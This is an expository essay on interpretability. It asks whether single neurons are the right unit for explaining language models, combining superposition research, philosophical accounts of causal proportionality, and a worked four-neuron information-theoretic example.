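# Polysemantic neurons and whether the single neuron is the right grain for explaining language models

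## Neurons, features and causes of the right grain

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The rules it uses are somewhere in the billions of internal numbers that training adjusts, rather than written down by a programmer. The field of mechanistic interpretability tries to recover those rules by finding the parts of a network that cause its outputs and working out what each part does. The neuron, a single number inside the network that is high for some inputs and low for others, is the obvious part to start with. Neuroscience also focused on single neurons for about a century, with successes such as the discovery of cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges.

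A typical neuron in a language model responds to several unrelated kinds of text, and many researchers have concluded that explanations of these models should cite something other than neurons. Their conclusion depends on facts about networks and also on a standard for good explanations, which philosophers of causation call proportionality. By this standard, a cited cause should include everything that made a difference to the effect and nothing else.

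### What a neuron is

Almost all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector of numbers for every token, the residual stream, and each of its layers adds to that vector twice. An attention block brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward block (or MLP, for "multilayer perceptron") then works on each token's vector separately. Write x for the vector that enters the feed-forward block. The block computes m hidden numbers, the activations,

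a_i = σ(w_i · x + b_i), for i = 1, …, m,

and returns the sum a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + … + a_m v_m, up to a constant. Training fixes the vectors w_i and v_i and the number b_i. The function σ is nonlinear and acts on each number by itself; the simplest choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Neuron i is the activation a_i, after the nonlinearity and before the output matrix, whose columns are the vectors v_i. So w_i fixes what the neuron responds to and v_i fixes what it adds to the residual stream. Many recent models compute a_i as a product of two such terms, but there is still one number per neuron.

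Any list of m numbers can also be described along other axes, so it takes an argument to show that a_1 to a_m are special. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) supplies one. In the residual stream, one can multiply every vector by an invertible matrix and build the inverse into the weights that read from it, and the model computes exactly what it did before, so no axis there is special. An elementwise nonlinearity removes this freedom. For example, the ReLU turns the pair (1, −1) into (1, 0). If the pair is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (√2, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead. Axes that the architecture singles out in this way form a privileged basis, and Elhage and colleagues usually reserve the word "neuron" for them. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024), a survey of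 the units that causal studies of networks have used, applies the word to any single coordinate of any layer. The narrower sense is more useful for the question of grain, because only a privileged basis gives us a reason to expect training to align anything meaningful with single coordinates, though even then it may not.

### What a feature is

The word "feature" has caused more confusion, because researchers use it both for a property of the input, such as a curve or a positive sentiment, and for whatever inside the network represents that property. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) recommends the distinction that philosophers of mind draw between the content of a representation and its vehicle. A feature, then, is a content, meaning a property of the input that the network represents and uses. Its vehicle is a feature direction, a pattern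 of activity across the neurons of a layer. In a layer of three neurons, the direction (0, 1, 0) is the second neuron alone, while (0.6, 0.8, 0) combines the first two in a ratio of 3 to 4.

Describing features as directions assumes that representation is linear. If several features are present at once, with strengths s_1, s_2, … and directions d_1, d_2, …, the layer's activity is the sum s_1 d_1 + s_2 d_2 + …. The best known support comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for single words, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". Elhage and colleagues expect linearity to be widespread, because most of a network's computation is linear and a later neuron can detect a linear feature in one step. Mueller and colleagues point to exceptions, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle.

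Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions of a feature and commit to none. The first counts any function of the input, but this makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat", which seems wrong. The second counts only properties that humans understand, but a network may well use a property nobody has thought of. The third, which they use as a working definition, counts a property as a feature if a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to it. They call this slightly circular. It also makes the single neuron the ideal unit for representing a feature by definition, so a neuron with mixed responses appears as a symptom of a network too small for its task. This definition is therefore probably a poor starting point for asking whether neurons are the right unit.

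### The neuron for cats and cars

The standard example of a mixed neuron comes from vision. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe neuron 4e:55 in InceptionV1, an image classifier, which responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To check whether these share some hidden likeness, they used feature visualization, which starts from an arbitrary image and alters it step by step to activate the neuron as strongly as possible. The resulting images contain cats' eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common shape behind them. A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic, and one that responds to only one feature is called monosemantic.

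Under that definition, a neuron is polysemantic only if the inputs it responds to are unrelated. InceptionV1 also has neurons that respond to dog heads facing either left or right. The two views differ greatly in their pixels, but these neurons are not polysemantic, because both views share one property that is useful to the network. The same network contains many neurons that each respond to a single feature, and the evidence is best for the curve detectors. Olah and colleagues showed them artificial curves, and each detector fired only near its own orientation. When they rotated an image that had made one detector fire, that detector gradually stopped firing and the one for the next orientation started. They also set the weights of a replacement by hand, based on their account of how curve detection works, and it behaved much like the original. Some single neurons can therefore be understood.

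The way InceptionV1 represents cars suggests why a network might mix cats with cars. One of its middle layers has a neuron that detects cars and hardly anything else, by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no such neuron, and the car feature is spread over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition. They think it saves neurons because later layers can distinguish cars from dogs by the overall pattern, as long as the two seldom appear in the same picture.

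In the general definition given by Elhage and colleagues, a layer is in superposition when it represents more features than it has dimensions, which for the activations of a feed-forward block means more features than neurons. In a space of m dimensions, at most m directions can be at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with m. A network can use these directions to represent extra features, but because they overlap slightly, one active feature makes others look faintly active. Elhage and colleagues call this effect interference. It does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because two overlapping features then rarely occur together and the nonlinearity can filter out much of the faint activity that remains. A worked example shows that superposition does occur in small artificial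 networks, but it remains a hypothesis for full-sized models.

Superposition causes polysemanticity, but polysemanticity can also occur without superposition. A layer with two neurons and two features has room to give each feature its own neuron, yet it could place both features along diagonals, so that each neuron responds to both. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes this distinction and also cites a figure that suggests how rare clean neurons may be in language models. When the language model GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of the much older GPT-2, the explanations captured more than half of the variance in activity for only 5,203 neurons, under 2 percent. This is not a count of monosemantic neurons, because a neuron may track one property that GPT-4 failed to recognise or that is hard to describe briefly.

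### Sophie and the scarlet target

In 1992, Stephen Yablo gave the example of a pigeon, Sophie, who has been trained to peck at red targets and only at red targets. She sees a scarlet target and pecks. Yablo's answer was that she pecked because the target was red, not because it was scarlet. Scarlet is too specific, since she would have pecked at any other shade of red, and having some colour or other is too general, since she pecks only at red.

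Yablo, in *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, turns the intuition into two conditions. A cause must be required for its effect, in the sense that "nothing less would have done", and it must be enough, in the sense that "nothing more was needed". To make this precise he defines a relation between possible causes. One of them, x, screens off another, y, from the effect if the effect would still have occurred had x occurred without y. He also counts a more general property as a part of a more specific one, so that being red is part of being scarlet. The principle is then that c causes e only if

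(i) no part of c screens c off from e, and
(ii) c screens off everything of which c is a part.

Of the three properties, only redness meets both conditions. Sophie would still have pecked at a target that was red but not scarlet, so redness screens scarlet off, and scarlet fails the first condition. Being coloured fails the second because she would not have pecked at a target that was coloured but not red.

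In this form, proportionality is a condition on being a cause at all, which is hard to accept. If the scarlet target is replaced with a blue one, the pecking stops, so the scarlet surely had something to do with it. Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, repeats a clearer example from Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober, in which a quantity Y depends on a quantity X, and X = 3 and X = 22 both give Y = 6. If X is 3, then Y = 6 did not require X = 3, but it would be absurd to deny that X = 3 was the cause.

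Woodward therefore separates whether something is a cause from how good an explanation it makes. His minimal test for whether something is a cause uses interventions. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value from outside while the rest of the system runs as usual, and X causes Y if at least one intervention that changes X would also change Y. By this test, redness and scarlet both cause the peck.

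Networks are ideal subjects for such a test. A researcher can stop the computation at a layer, overwrite one activation and let the computation go on, which no neuroscientist can do with anything like the same precision. Mueller and colleagues write the size of the result as an indirect effect,

IE = m(x | z = z_1) − m(x | do(z = z_2)),

where x is the input, z is the neuron, z_1 is the value it takes of its own accord, z_2 is the value that the researcher imposes, and m is some measure of the output, for instance the probability of a particular next word. An ablation is an intervention that sets the neuron to zero or to its average over many inputs.

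If ablating a neuron changes the output, the neuron is a cause of that output by Woodward's minimal test. Ablation studies can therefore show that a neuron matters, and by how much on a given input, but they don't show that it has the right grain. Similarly, if a pigeon pecks at a scarlet target but not at a blue one, its trainer can't tell from this alone whether it is responding to red or to scarlet.

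### Falsity, omission and the choice of variable

Woodward describes two ways in which a true causal claim might still be stated at the wrong grain. It can imply a dependence that does not exist, which he calls falsity, or fail to convey one that does, which he calls omission. His blog post *Proportionality* explains that "Some colour or other made Sophie peck" is an example of falsity, since it implies that she would peck at a blue target. "Scarlet made her peck" is an example of omission, since it is true but does not indicate that she would also peck at crimson. Woodward treats proportionality as a matter of degree. If several explanations of the same effect use different variables and all pass the minimal test, one should prefer the explanation that most fully conveys the dependences that hold, other things being equal.

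The requirement is comparative because Laura Franklin-Hall found a counterexample to Woodward's earlier version, which required only that changes in the cause line up with changes in the effect. Her counterexample is a variable with just two values, scarlet and cyan. Sophie pecks at scarlet and not at cyan, so cause and effect line up perfectly, but the variable omits nearly everything about her habits. This defect shows only when the variable is compared with a better one, red or not red. An experimenter who tries a neuron on two kinds of prompt and finds that it separates them perfectly could make the same mistake.

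Proportionality also differs from one-to-one matching. Woodward (2009), in *Causation in Biology*, calls a causal relation more specific the closer it comes to having one cause for one effect. The relation in which 3 and 22 both lead to 6 is not specific in that sense, but an explanation that states the whole function is proportional because it omits nothing and implies nothing false. Polysemantic neurons are very obviously unspecific, and it is easy to conclude from this alone, mistakenly, that they are disproportionate.

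Woodward also allows very fine descriptions. A variable that distinguishes every shade in the spectrum, together with a rule for which shades lead to a peck, conveys exactly what "red" conveys, at greater length. Proportionality permits the coarser word but doesn't require it. By the same reasoning, a complete list of a layer's activations would pass if it came with the function that leads from them to the output, so the complaint about neurons can only concern explanations that cite one neuron or a few. But Woodward compares only explanations that someone can actually produce, which limits the appeal to a complete list. Saying that a model's answer follows in principle from its activations doesn't explain the answer, just as saying that stock prices follow in principle from physics doesn't explain the stock market.

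### The argument against the single neuron

With these definitions the argument takes six steps.

1. A feed-forward layer of a language model represents more features than it has neurons.
2. Most of its neurons therefore respond to several unrelated features. An explanation that cites one such neuron lumps together features that make different differences, and so it is too coarse.
3. Each feature extends over several neurons. An explanation that cites one of them picks out a fragment of the feature direction, and so it is too fine.
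4. Most of what a language model does depends on features.
5. A good causal explanation is proportional to its explanandum, the effect that it is meant to explain.
6. So the single neuron is a disproportionate grain for explaining most of what a language model does.

The demand for proportionality is conceptual, and no experiment on a network could refute it. The claim that features outnumber neurons is empirical, and the evidence for it is indirect. Nobody has a complete list of a model's features, and Elhage and colleagues write of their small networks that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

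If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to more than one feature, but it doesn't follow that most do. Suppose a ReLU layer has 1,000 neurons and represents 1,500 features, each with its own direction. Because activations are never negative, each neuron provides only one direction that involves no other neuron. At most 1,000 features can therefore have a neuron's axis to themselves, and at least 500 must spread over two or more neurons. Some neurons must then carry more than one feature. But 998 neurons could still carry one feature each while the last two carried the remaining 502. Such a network would suffer severe interference, and training may never produce it, but the count doesn't rule it out. Whether most neurons mix features, and whether most features spread over several neurons, has to be checked in each model.

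The claim that behaviour depends on features is the hardest of the six to classify. If a feature is defined as a property that the network uses, the claim is nearly true by definition, and the substantive claim is the one about numbers. The claim about behaviour is empirical if features are identified by a method that does not presuppose that the network uses them. Even then, it is qualified by "most", which allows for outputs that vary with the activity of one neuron regardless of which inputs excite it.

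Whether a neuron can be both "too coarse" and "too fine" at once is open to dispute. No shade is both broader and narrower than red, so the phrases may mean something different for networks than they do in the pigeon example.

Researchers also have practical reasons to keep working with neurons. Mueller and colleagues note that a researcher can test every neuron in a model. A layer has infinitely many possible directions, and to find the interesting ones researchers usually train an auxiliary model, whose errors then enter the explanation. Even sets of neurons are too numerous to search, since a layer of m neurons has 2^m of them. A proportional explanation may be worth these difficulties, but they do mean that a neuron should not be rejected in favor of a direction nobody has found.

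Applying the argument to a particular case means asking what is being explained and in contrast to which alternatives, what the neuron leaves out, and what irrelevant detail it adds. The first question has to be settled before the others, because Woodward's ranking is defined only once the effect is fixed. Williams and colleagues go further and doubt that a network has one true decomposition, as opposed to several that suit different purposes.

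Whether a neuron's value explains an outcome depends on the contrast in question, as neuron 4e:55 shows. If InceptionV1 labels a picture "sports car", someone might ask why it chose that label rather than "tabby cat". The neuron is high for both, so its value does little to explain the choice. An explanation that cites it leaves out any other neurons that carry the car feature and includes a sensitivity to whiskers that is irrelevant to this picture. Someone might instead ask why a neuron in the next layer with a strong connection to 4e:55 was high on this picture rather than low. If that connection dominates, the value of 4e:55 may be the right explanation, and one that mentions cars would leave out that a cat would have had the same effect.

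## A small network worked by hand

The argument against using the single neuron as the unit of explanation is that a neuron mixes several features and holds only a fragment of each. A layer of four neurons is enough to show both problems, and small enough that we can calculate exactly how much of an explanation one neuron provides.

### Six features on four neurons

The layer has four neurons, A, B, C and D, and represents six features, one for each pair of neurons. Feature AB might be French text and feature CD a legal citation, but any six unrelated features would do. When a feature is present, it sets its two neurons to 1 and leaves the others at 0, so AB produces the activity (1, 1, 0, 0) and BD produces (0, 1, 0, 1). We assume for now that exactly one feature is present at a time and that all six are equally likely.

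This layer is in superposition, since it has six features and four dimensions. Each neuron responds to three features, and each feature occupies two neurons. To recover AB, a neuron in a later layer can compute

ReLU(A + B − 1).

The sum A + B is 2 when the feature is AB, 1 when it is AC, AD, BC or BD, and 0 when it is CD. The 1s are interference from features that share a neuron with AB. Subtracting 1 and applying the ReLU turns the values 2, 1 and 0 into 1, 0 and 0, so the readout is exact, and the same method works for the other five features. However, the subtraction also weakens a feature that is only partly present. If AB had a strength of 0.75, the readout would be 0.5, and at a strength of 0.5 or below it would be 0.

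### How much neuron A tells us about AB

Take the answer to "is AB present?" as the explanandum, and call it E. The usual measure of how uncertain the answer is, before anyone looks at the layer, is its entropy. For a variable X with values x,

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x).

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The answer E is "yes" with a probability of only 1/6, which makes "no" a good guess, so its entropy is lower:

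H(E) = (1/6) log₂ 6 + (5/6) log₂ (6/5) ≈ 0.65 bits.

Now look at neuron A. Half the time it is off, and then AB is certainly absent. When it is on, the feature is AB, AC or AD with equal probability, which leaves 0.92 bits of uncertainty about E. The average over the two cases is 0.46 bits. This is the conditional entropy H(E | A), the uncertainty about E that remains on average for someone who knows A. The reduction is the mutual information,

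I(E; A) = H(E) − H(E | A) ≈ 0.65 − 0.46 = 0.19 bits.

Neuron A therefore supplies less than a third of the information needed to tell whether AB is present. A is on half the time, so its entropy is 1 bit, but only 0.19 bits of that concern AB. The other 0.81 bits, the conditional entropy H(A | E), are irrelevant to whether AB is present. For example, they separate AC from BC.

Philosophers of science introduced these quantities into the study of causation to measure specificity. Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, proposed the mutual information between a cause and its effect, on condition that interventions set the cause's values. Bourrat (2019), in *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity*, replied that this captures how many different effects one can get by varying the cause, but not how close the relation comes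 to one cause for one effect. In his example, a gene in one strain of bacteria has two variants, one of which makes the bacteria resist an antibiotic. In another strain the gene has four variants, two that give resistance and two that do not. The mutual information is 1 bit in both strains if the variants are equally likely, although in the second strain some changes of variant have no effect. Bourrat's own measure is the variation of information,

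VI(E; C) = H(E | C) + H(C | E),

where C is the cause. The first term is above zero if knowing the cause leaves the effect open, and the second if several values of the cause lead to the same effect. The sum is 0 for the first strain and 1 bit for the second. Whether such measures also capture proportionality is a further question, which *Quantifying proportionality and the limits of higher level causation and explanation* (2023) takes up.

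The same calculation is possible for other candidate causes of E in the four-neuron layer. All figures are in bits.

| Cited cause | Entropy of the cause | Supplied about AB | Missing about AB | Irrelevant to AB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.46 | 0.81 |
| Neurons A and B, each with its value | 1.92 | 0.65 | 0 | 1.27 |
| The sum A + B | 1.25 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.60 |
| All four neurons, each with its value | 2.58 | 0.65 | 0 | 1.93 |
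| Whether A and B are both on | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0 | 0 |

The whole layer contains all the information about AB, but it carries 2.58 bits in total because it also identifies which of the other five features is present when AB is absent. The conjunction of A and B fits exactly because it is what the readout computes. The sum A + B, which is the activity along the feature direction of AB, still contains 0.60 bits of interference that only the threshold removes. Even the feature direction is therefore not quite the right variable unless we include how the next layer uses it.

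Neuron A and the pair A and B have the same variation of information, 1.27 bits, although the pair determines the answer and neuron A alone does not. The two terms are therefore more useful for the question of grain when reported separately than when summed. The sum also depends on the size of the variables, so Bourrat recommends dividing it by the joint entropy of cause and effect before comparing two causes. The whole layer does worse than neuron A before this division (1.93 against 1.27 bits) but better after it (0.75 against 0.87).

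These numbers hold only for this question and this distribution of features. Griffiths and colleagues stress that specificity is not well defined until one assigns probabilities to the states of the cause. If AB were present half the time and each of the other features a tenth of the time, neuron A would supply 0.40 bits of the 1 bit needed to tell whether AB is present. The choice of question matters even more. If all six features are again equally likely, identifying which one is present takes 2.58 bits. Neuron A supplies 1 of them and carries nothing irrelevant. If the question is whether the feature is one of AB, AC and AD, neuron A provides the full answer and no other information.

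Bourrat discusses a rule for choosing a grain, due to Pocheville and colleagues, that fits this pattern. The rule is to merge values of the cause, which lowers its entropy, as far as possible without losing any mutual information with the effect. For AB, this reduces the layer's six patterns of activity to two, "A and B both on" and everything else. Bourrat cautions that the best grain for a single experiment may not suit a wider research programme, in which scientists perform the same kind of intervention on many systems and need to compare the results. Someone who wants to explain all six features of this layer has the same difficulty, because the merged variable for AB does not distinguish between the other five.

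### Switching neurons on and off

Intervening on the layer gives a somewhat different picture from observing it. Switching A off disables AB, AC and AD but leaves BC, BD and CD unaffected. With A at zero, for example, AB produces only (0, 1, 0, 0), and every readout is zero. A researcher who tested this ablation only on French text would see the readout for AB fall from 1 to 0 and might conclude that A is the French neuron. But ablating B would also reduce that readout to 0. The two effects add up to 200 percent of the readout because it needs both neurons.

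Ablating A by setting it to its average value of 1/2 has different effects. When AB is present, its readout drops to 0.5. When BC is present, the readouts for AB and AC, which should be zero, rise to 0.5. The result of an ablation may depend on the choice of replacement value, which has little to do with the hypothesis being tested.

Switching A on when no other neuron in the layer is active produces none of the six features, since 1 + 0 − 1 is zero. But if BC is already present, switching A on gives the activity (1, 1, 1, 0), and AB and AC read as present along with BC. The effect of switching A on therefore depends on which other neurons are active. Suppose a researcher sets A to 0 or 1 at random and lets the other neurons respond to the input as usual. The mutual information between A and the readout for AB is then 0.31 bits, compared with 0.19 bits when the researcher only observes the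 network. The two figures differ because A and B normally tend not to be on together, and setting A at random removes that dependence.

The example so far has relied on only one feature being present at a time. If features can occur together and their activities add, the simple readouts fail. When AC and BD occur together, the activity is (1, 1, 1, 1), and all six features read as present. AB with CD gives the same activity, as does AD with BC, so no readout could tell these three combinations apart. Pairs of features that share a neuron can still be identified. AB and AC together give (2, 1, 1, 0), from which the simple readouts wrongly report AD and BC as well, but no other pair of features produces that activity, so a more elaborate readout could identify the pair.

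This is why superposition needs sparse features. Suppose each of the six features is present independently with probability p. At p = 0.2, 47 percent of the inputs that contain any feature contain at least two. At p = 0.01, only 2.5 percent do. A layer that fails on those inputs may still be much better than one that represents only four features.

### What trained networks do

One can design such a layer on paper, but would training ever produce it? Elhage and colleagues addressed this with three small models. In the first, the input x is a list of feature values, each zero with some fixed probability and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The network compresses x into a shorter vector h and then tries to rebuild it:

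h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column W_i of the matrix W is the direction of feature i. Training minimises the squared error of x′, weighted by the importance I_i that the experimenters assign to each feature.

With five features of unequal importance and a two-dimensional vector h, the solution depends on sparsity, which is how often each feature is absent. If every feature is always present, the network represents the two most important ones at right angles and ignores the rest. When each feature is absent 80 percent of the time, the network represents four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 percent, it represents all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

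The loss explains the shift. For inputs that contain a single feature at full strength, Elhage and colleagues write it as

Σ_i I_i (1 − ReLU(‖W_i‖² + b_i))² + Σ_{i≠j} I_j ReLU(W_j · W_i + b_j)².

The first sum is the loss from failing to represent a feature, and the second is the loss from interference. Without the ReLU, any overlap between two directions would add to the second sum, and a linear network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions. With the ReLU, an overlap adds nothing if W_j · W_i + b_j is zero or negative. Opposite directions satisfy this without a bias, and a negative b_j extends it to directions with a small positive overlap. The four-neuron layer uses a negative bias in this way. Its directions have a squared length of 2 and overlaps of 1 or 0, so both sums vanish when b = −1. Less sparse inputs add terms to the loss in which several features interfere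 at once, and these terms make superposition less favorable when features are common.

For two features and one dimension, Elhage and colleagues compared the loss of three arrangements: keep the first feature, keep the second, or store both in opposite directions. As sparsity and importance vary, the best arrangement switches abruptly from one to another.

This model demonstrates superposition, but it can't tell us anything about neurons because its hidden layer, like the residual stream, has no privileged basis. Whether a single coordinate of h looks monosemantic depends on an arbitrary choice of axes.

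The second model also applies a ReLU to the hidden layer, h = ReLU(Wx), which makes individual neurons different from other directions in the layer. Elhage and colleagues gave it ten features and five neurons. When features are present at least half the time, every neuron is monosemantic. At somewhat lower frequencies, the three most important features each have their own neuron, and the next three share the remaining two neurons in a sort of binary code. When each feature is present at most 4 percent of the time, every feature corresponds to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form exactly ten pairs, so this is the same code as in the hand-built layer, with one more neuron.

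For each level of sparsity they trained 1,000 networks and showed the one with the lowest loss, so the pair code is a very good solution for sparse features but not necessarily the one a particular training run finds. They also acknowledge a more serious weakness in the model, which is that the hidden ReLU does nothing useful for the task. If the hidden layer has biases, training makes them positive, which keeps the neurons in the range where they behave linearly.

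The third model removes this weakness by using the ReLU to compute the absolute value of each feature, which may now be negative. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), each feature takes two neurons if nothing is shared, so the model's 40 neurons can handle only 20 of its 100 features without sharing. When features are present at least 30 percent of the time, all neurons are monosemantic. At 3 percent, a few neurons are highly polysemantic and represent the less important features, while the neurons for the most important ones remain monosemantic. At 0.1 percent, every neuron is highly polysemantic. So the same layer can contain both kinds of neuron, and how many there are of each depends on the statistics of the data as well as the number of neurons.

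Many of the mixed neurons in this model have one primary feature with a large weight and some secondary features with small weights. Their strongest activations nearly all come from the primary feature, so anyone who looked only at the inputs that activate such a neuron most would call it monosemantic. Elhage and colleagues note that researchers have found the same pattern in language models.

They also traced how some of the shared neurons work. One neuron might read two features with weights 2 and −1/2 and write to their outputs with weights 1/2 and 2. If the first feature is 1, the neuron's activation is 2, which adds the correct 1 to the first output but a spurious 4 to the second. If the second feature is −1, the activation is 1/2, which adds the correct 1 to the second output and a spurious 1/4 to the first. A second neuron suppresses the second output whenever the large error would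 occur. An explanation of the second output that cited only one of these neurons would miss half the mechanism, and ablating the suppressing neuron would make the output show a feature that was absent from the input.

Which features end up together also depends on how they occur in the data. In further experiments with the first model, features that always occur together took directions at right angles where there was room, and features that never occur together took opposite directions. Networks that learn from similar data may therefore develop the same mixture. Finding the same neuron in two networks is some evidence that its response is not an accident, but it doesn't establish that the neuron represents a single feature.

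### Two features in one dimension

How many features a layer represents depends on what kind of readout counts. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory and its applications, work through the smallest case. Two features f₁ and f₂ are each present with probability p, independently of each other, and share a single number h = f₁ − f₂. A decoder that takes ReLU(h) for the first and ReLU(−h) for the second is right unless both are present, in which case h is zero and both seem absent. The share of each feature's variance that it recovers is

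R² = 1 − p/(1 − p),

which is 0.89 for p = 0.1 and approaches 1 as the features become rarer. The best linear decoder recovers exactly half of the variance, however rare they are.

In the four-neuron layer the gap is smaller. With one feature present at a time, the best linear estimate of AB recovers 60 percent of its variance, and the ReLU readout recovers all of it. The practical consequence is the same. Researchers often test for a feature with a linear probe, which predicts the feature from a weighted sum of activations. As Shi and colleagues point out, a low score doesn't imply that the feature is absent, because the next layer has a nonlinearity that the probe lacks.

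A nonlinear readout cannot recover all the lost information, though. Shi and colleagues place three features at angles of 120 degrees in a plane. A ReLU decoder perfectly recovers any one of them on its own, but if all three are present at equal strength, their directions cancel and the activity is the same as for an empty input. Different inputs also produce the same activity in the cases of AC and BD, and of AB and CD.

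### Mixed neurons without superposition

Activations in a ReLU layer are never negative, so to place two features along the diagonals of two neurons, we can have both neurons rest at 1. The first feature raises both neurons by 1/2, and the second raises the first neuron by 1/2 and lowers the second neuron by 1/2. Both neurons respond to both features, but the features don't interfere, even when both are present. The sum of the two activations, minus 2, gives exactly the first feature, and the first activation minus the second gives exactly the second feature.

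A single neuron still does badly here. If each feature is present half the time, determining whether the first is present takes 1 bit of information. The first neuron supplies only half of that bit, along with a full bit of irrelevant information. It mixes two features, and each feature extends over two neurons, so both complaints in the argument hold even though features do not outnumber neurons in this network. The remedy is different, because rotating the axes here gives each feature its own coordinate, whereas no rotation can separate six features in four dimensions.

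Polysemantic neurons can also arise by accident. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Lecomte and colleagues of networks with at least as many neurons as features. The random initial weights may favour the same neuron for several features, and pressure towards sparse activity, or noise, can then keep those features on that neuron even though others are free. Lecomte and colleagues proved this for simplified settings and observed it in trained models. So even a high count of polysemantic neurons can't show that a layer is in superposition. Shi and colleagues would require evidence that one can recover more features from the layer than it has dimensions.

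When two features land by accident on neuron A and on no other neuron, only half of the argument against single-neuron explanations applies. An explanation of one feature that cites A is too coarse, because A is also on for the other feature and ablating A removes both. But neither feature extends beyond A, so it would be wrong to object that the neuron holds only a fragment of a feature.

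## Whether a unit can be too coarse and too fine at once

A neuron is supposed to be too coarse because it mixes several features and too fine because it holds only a fragment of each. In Yablo's pigeon example, the candidate properties lie on one scale from scarlet to coloured. None of them could be both too coarse and too fine, because a property that is too fine is still enough to make the pigeon peck, and one that is too coarse is not. If "coarse" and "fine" mean the same for neurons as they do for colours, the argument seems to contradict itself.

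### Detail and extent

Descriptions of a cause differ in how determinate they are, as "scarlet" is more determinate than "red", and in how much of the system they cover. A description that covers little may still be very detailed. For example, an engineer can measure one piston to the nearest micrometre, or report only that the whole engine is running. *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation*, a philosophy paper that builds on Yablo, distinguishes the two in a footnote but then treats them alike, because in both cases the lower-level state determines the higher-level one, and several lower-level states can usually produce the same higher-level state.

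A neuron and a feature do not meet that condition. In the layer of four neurons A, B, C and D, feature AB is present when A and B are both on. The state of all four neurons determines whether AB is present, just as a shade determines whether something is red. Neuron A alone determines this only when it is off, because when A is on, the presence of AB depends on B.

*High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'* (Franklin-Hall, 2014) calls two variables distinct if their values can vary independently, and constrained if logic or metaphysics rules out some combination of values. Neurons A and B are distinct, because a researcher can set them to any of the four on/off combinations. The layer's full state and feature AB are constrained, and the feature is the coarser of the two. Neuron A and feature AB are also constrained, because AB can't be present while A is off, but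 neither is a coarser version of the other.

A method called causal feature learning describes the mismatch exactly. Like the rule of merging a cause's values, it groups states that have the same effect, but it considers every state an intervention could produce. The layer's neurons have 16 on-off patterns. The readout for AB is 1 in the four patterns where A and B are both on, and 0 in the other twelve. This division into two groups is the coarsest variable whose every value has a determinate effect, in the terms of *Proportionality, Determinate Intervention Effects, and High-Level Causation*.

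The full state of the layer distinguishes 16 patterns where two groups would do. AB reads as absent in all eight patterns with neuron A off and in four of the eight with A on, twelve in total. "A is off" is too fine a description of why AB reads as absent, because it covers only eight of those twelve, whereas "A is on" is too coarse, because AB reads as present in only four of the eight patterns it covers. The same neuron therefore has one value that is too fine and one that is too coarse, even judged by level of detail alone. Yablo's example doesn't show this possibility because all its candidates are nested, though colours need not be, since "scarlet or cyan" is neither broader nor narrower than red.

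Neuron A is too small in extent, because it is one neuron and the readout uses two. The feature covers both A and B, but it separates only "both on" from their other three joint values.

A neuron can also cover too little without mixing features. Suppose one feature turns on A and B together and no other feature affects either. A is then monosemantic, and an observer can read the feature from it without error, but switching on A alone still leaves the readout at 0. If two features instead share A and use no other neuron, later layers cannot separate them using what this layer adds to the residual stream, so any later effect of this layer depends only on A's value. A is then a poor guide to the input but the right variable for explaining what the layer does to the output.

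### Comparing variables that are not nested

Yablo's definition ranks two properties only when one is a more specific version of the other. Woodward's standard of avoiding falsity and omission doesn't require this, and Hitchcock's *Proportionality and Causal Dependence* quotes a version that allows any candidate variables. By that standard, "AB reads as present when A is on and as absent when A is off" is false, because AB reads as present in only four of the eight patterns where A is on. "A makes a difference if B is on" is true, but it includes B, so it is no longer a single-neuron explanation.

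Woodward also introduces a test he calls conditional irrelevance. A variable is detailed enough for an effect if, once its value is fixed, no further detail about the system makes a difference to that effect. Nothing else about the layer affects the readout for AB once it is fixed whether A and B are both on, but B still affects the readout if all that is fixed is that A is on. The test does not involve scales, so the objection from Yablo's example does not apply to it.

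In Hitchcock's example, a picture that weighs 32 pounds falls from a hook that holds up to 20. As with the shades of red, the exact weight explains the fall as well as "over 20 pounds" does, provided we also state the rule that the hook can't hold more than 20 pounds. Hitchcock prefers the exact weight because it also helps explain what the picture costs to ship and whether he can lift it, whereas "over 20 pounds" is tailored to one hook. Similarly, the full activity of a layer is more than any single feature requires, but it serves all the features at once.

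In reply, Woodward accepts the point and suggests applying proportionality to groups of variables. The temperature, pressure and volume of a gas form such a group because, to a good approximation, they account for one another without reference to molecules. In the four-neuron layer, we would then compare the group of four neurons with the group of six features. Either group determines all six readouts. Each readout depends on only one feature but on two neurons, and each neuron contributes to three readouts. The features therefore explain single effects more simply, although there are more of them to list. This advantage is slight when a feature occupies two neurons but would be large if it occupied hundreds.

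### Is the fault a lack of specificity?

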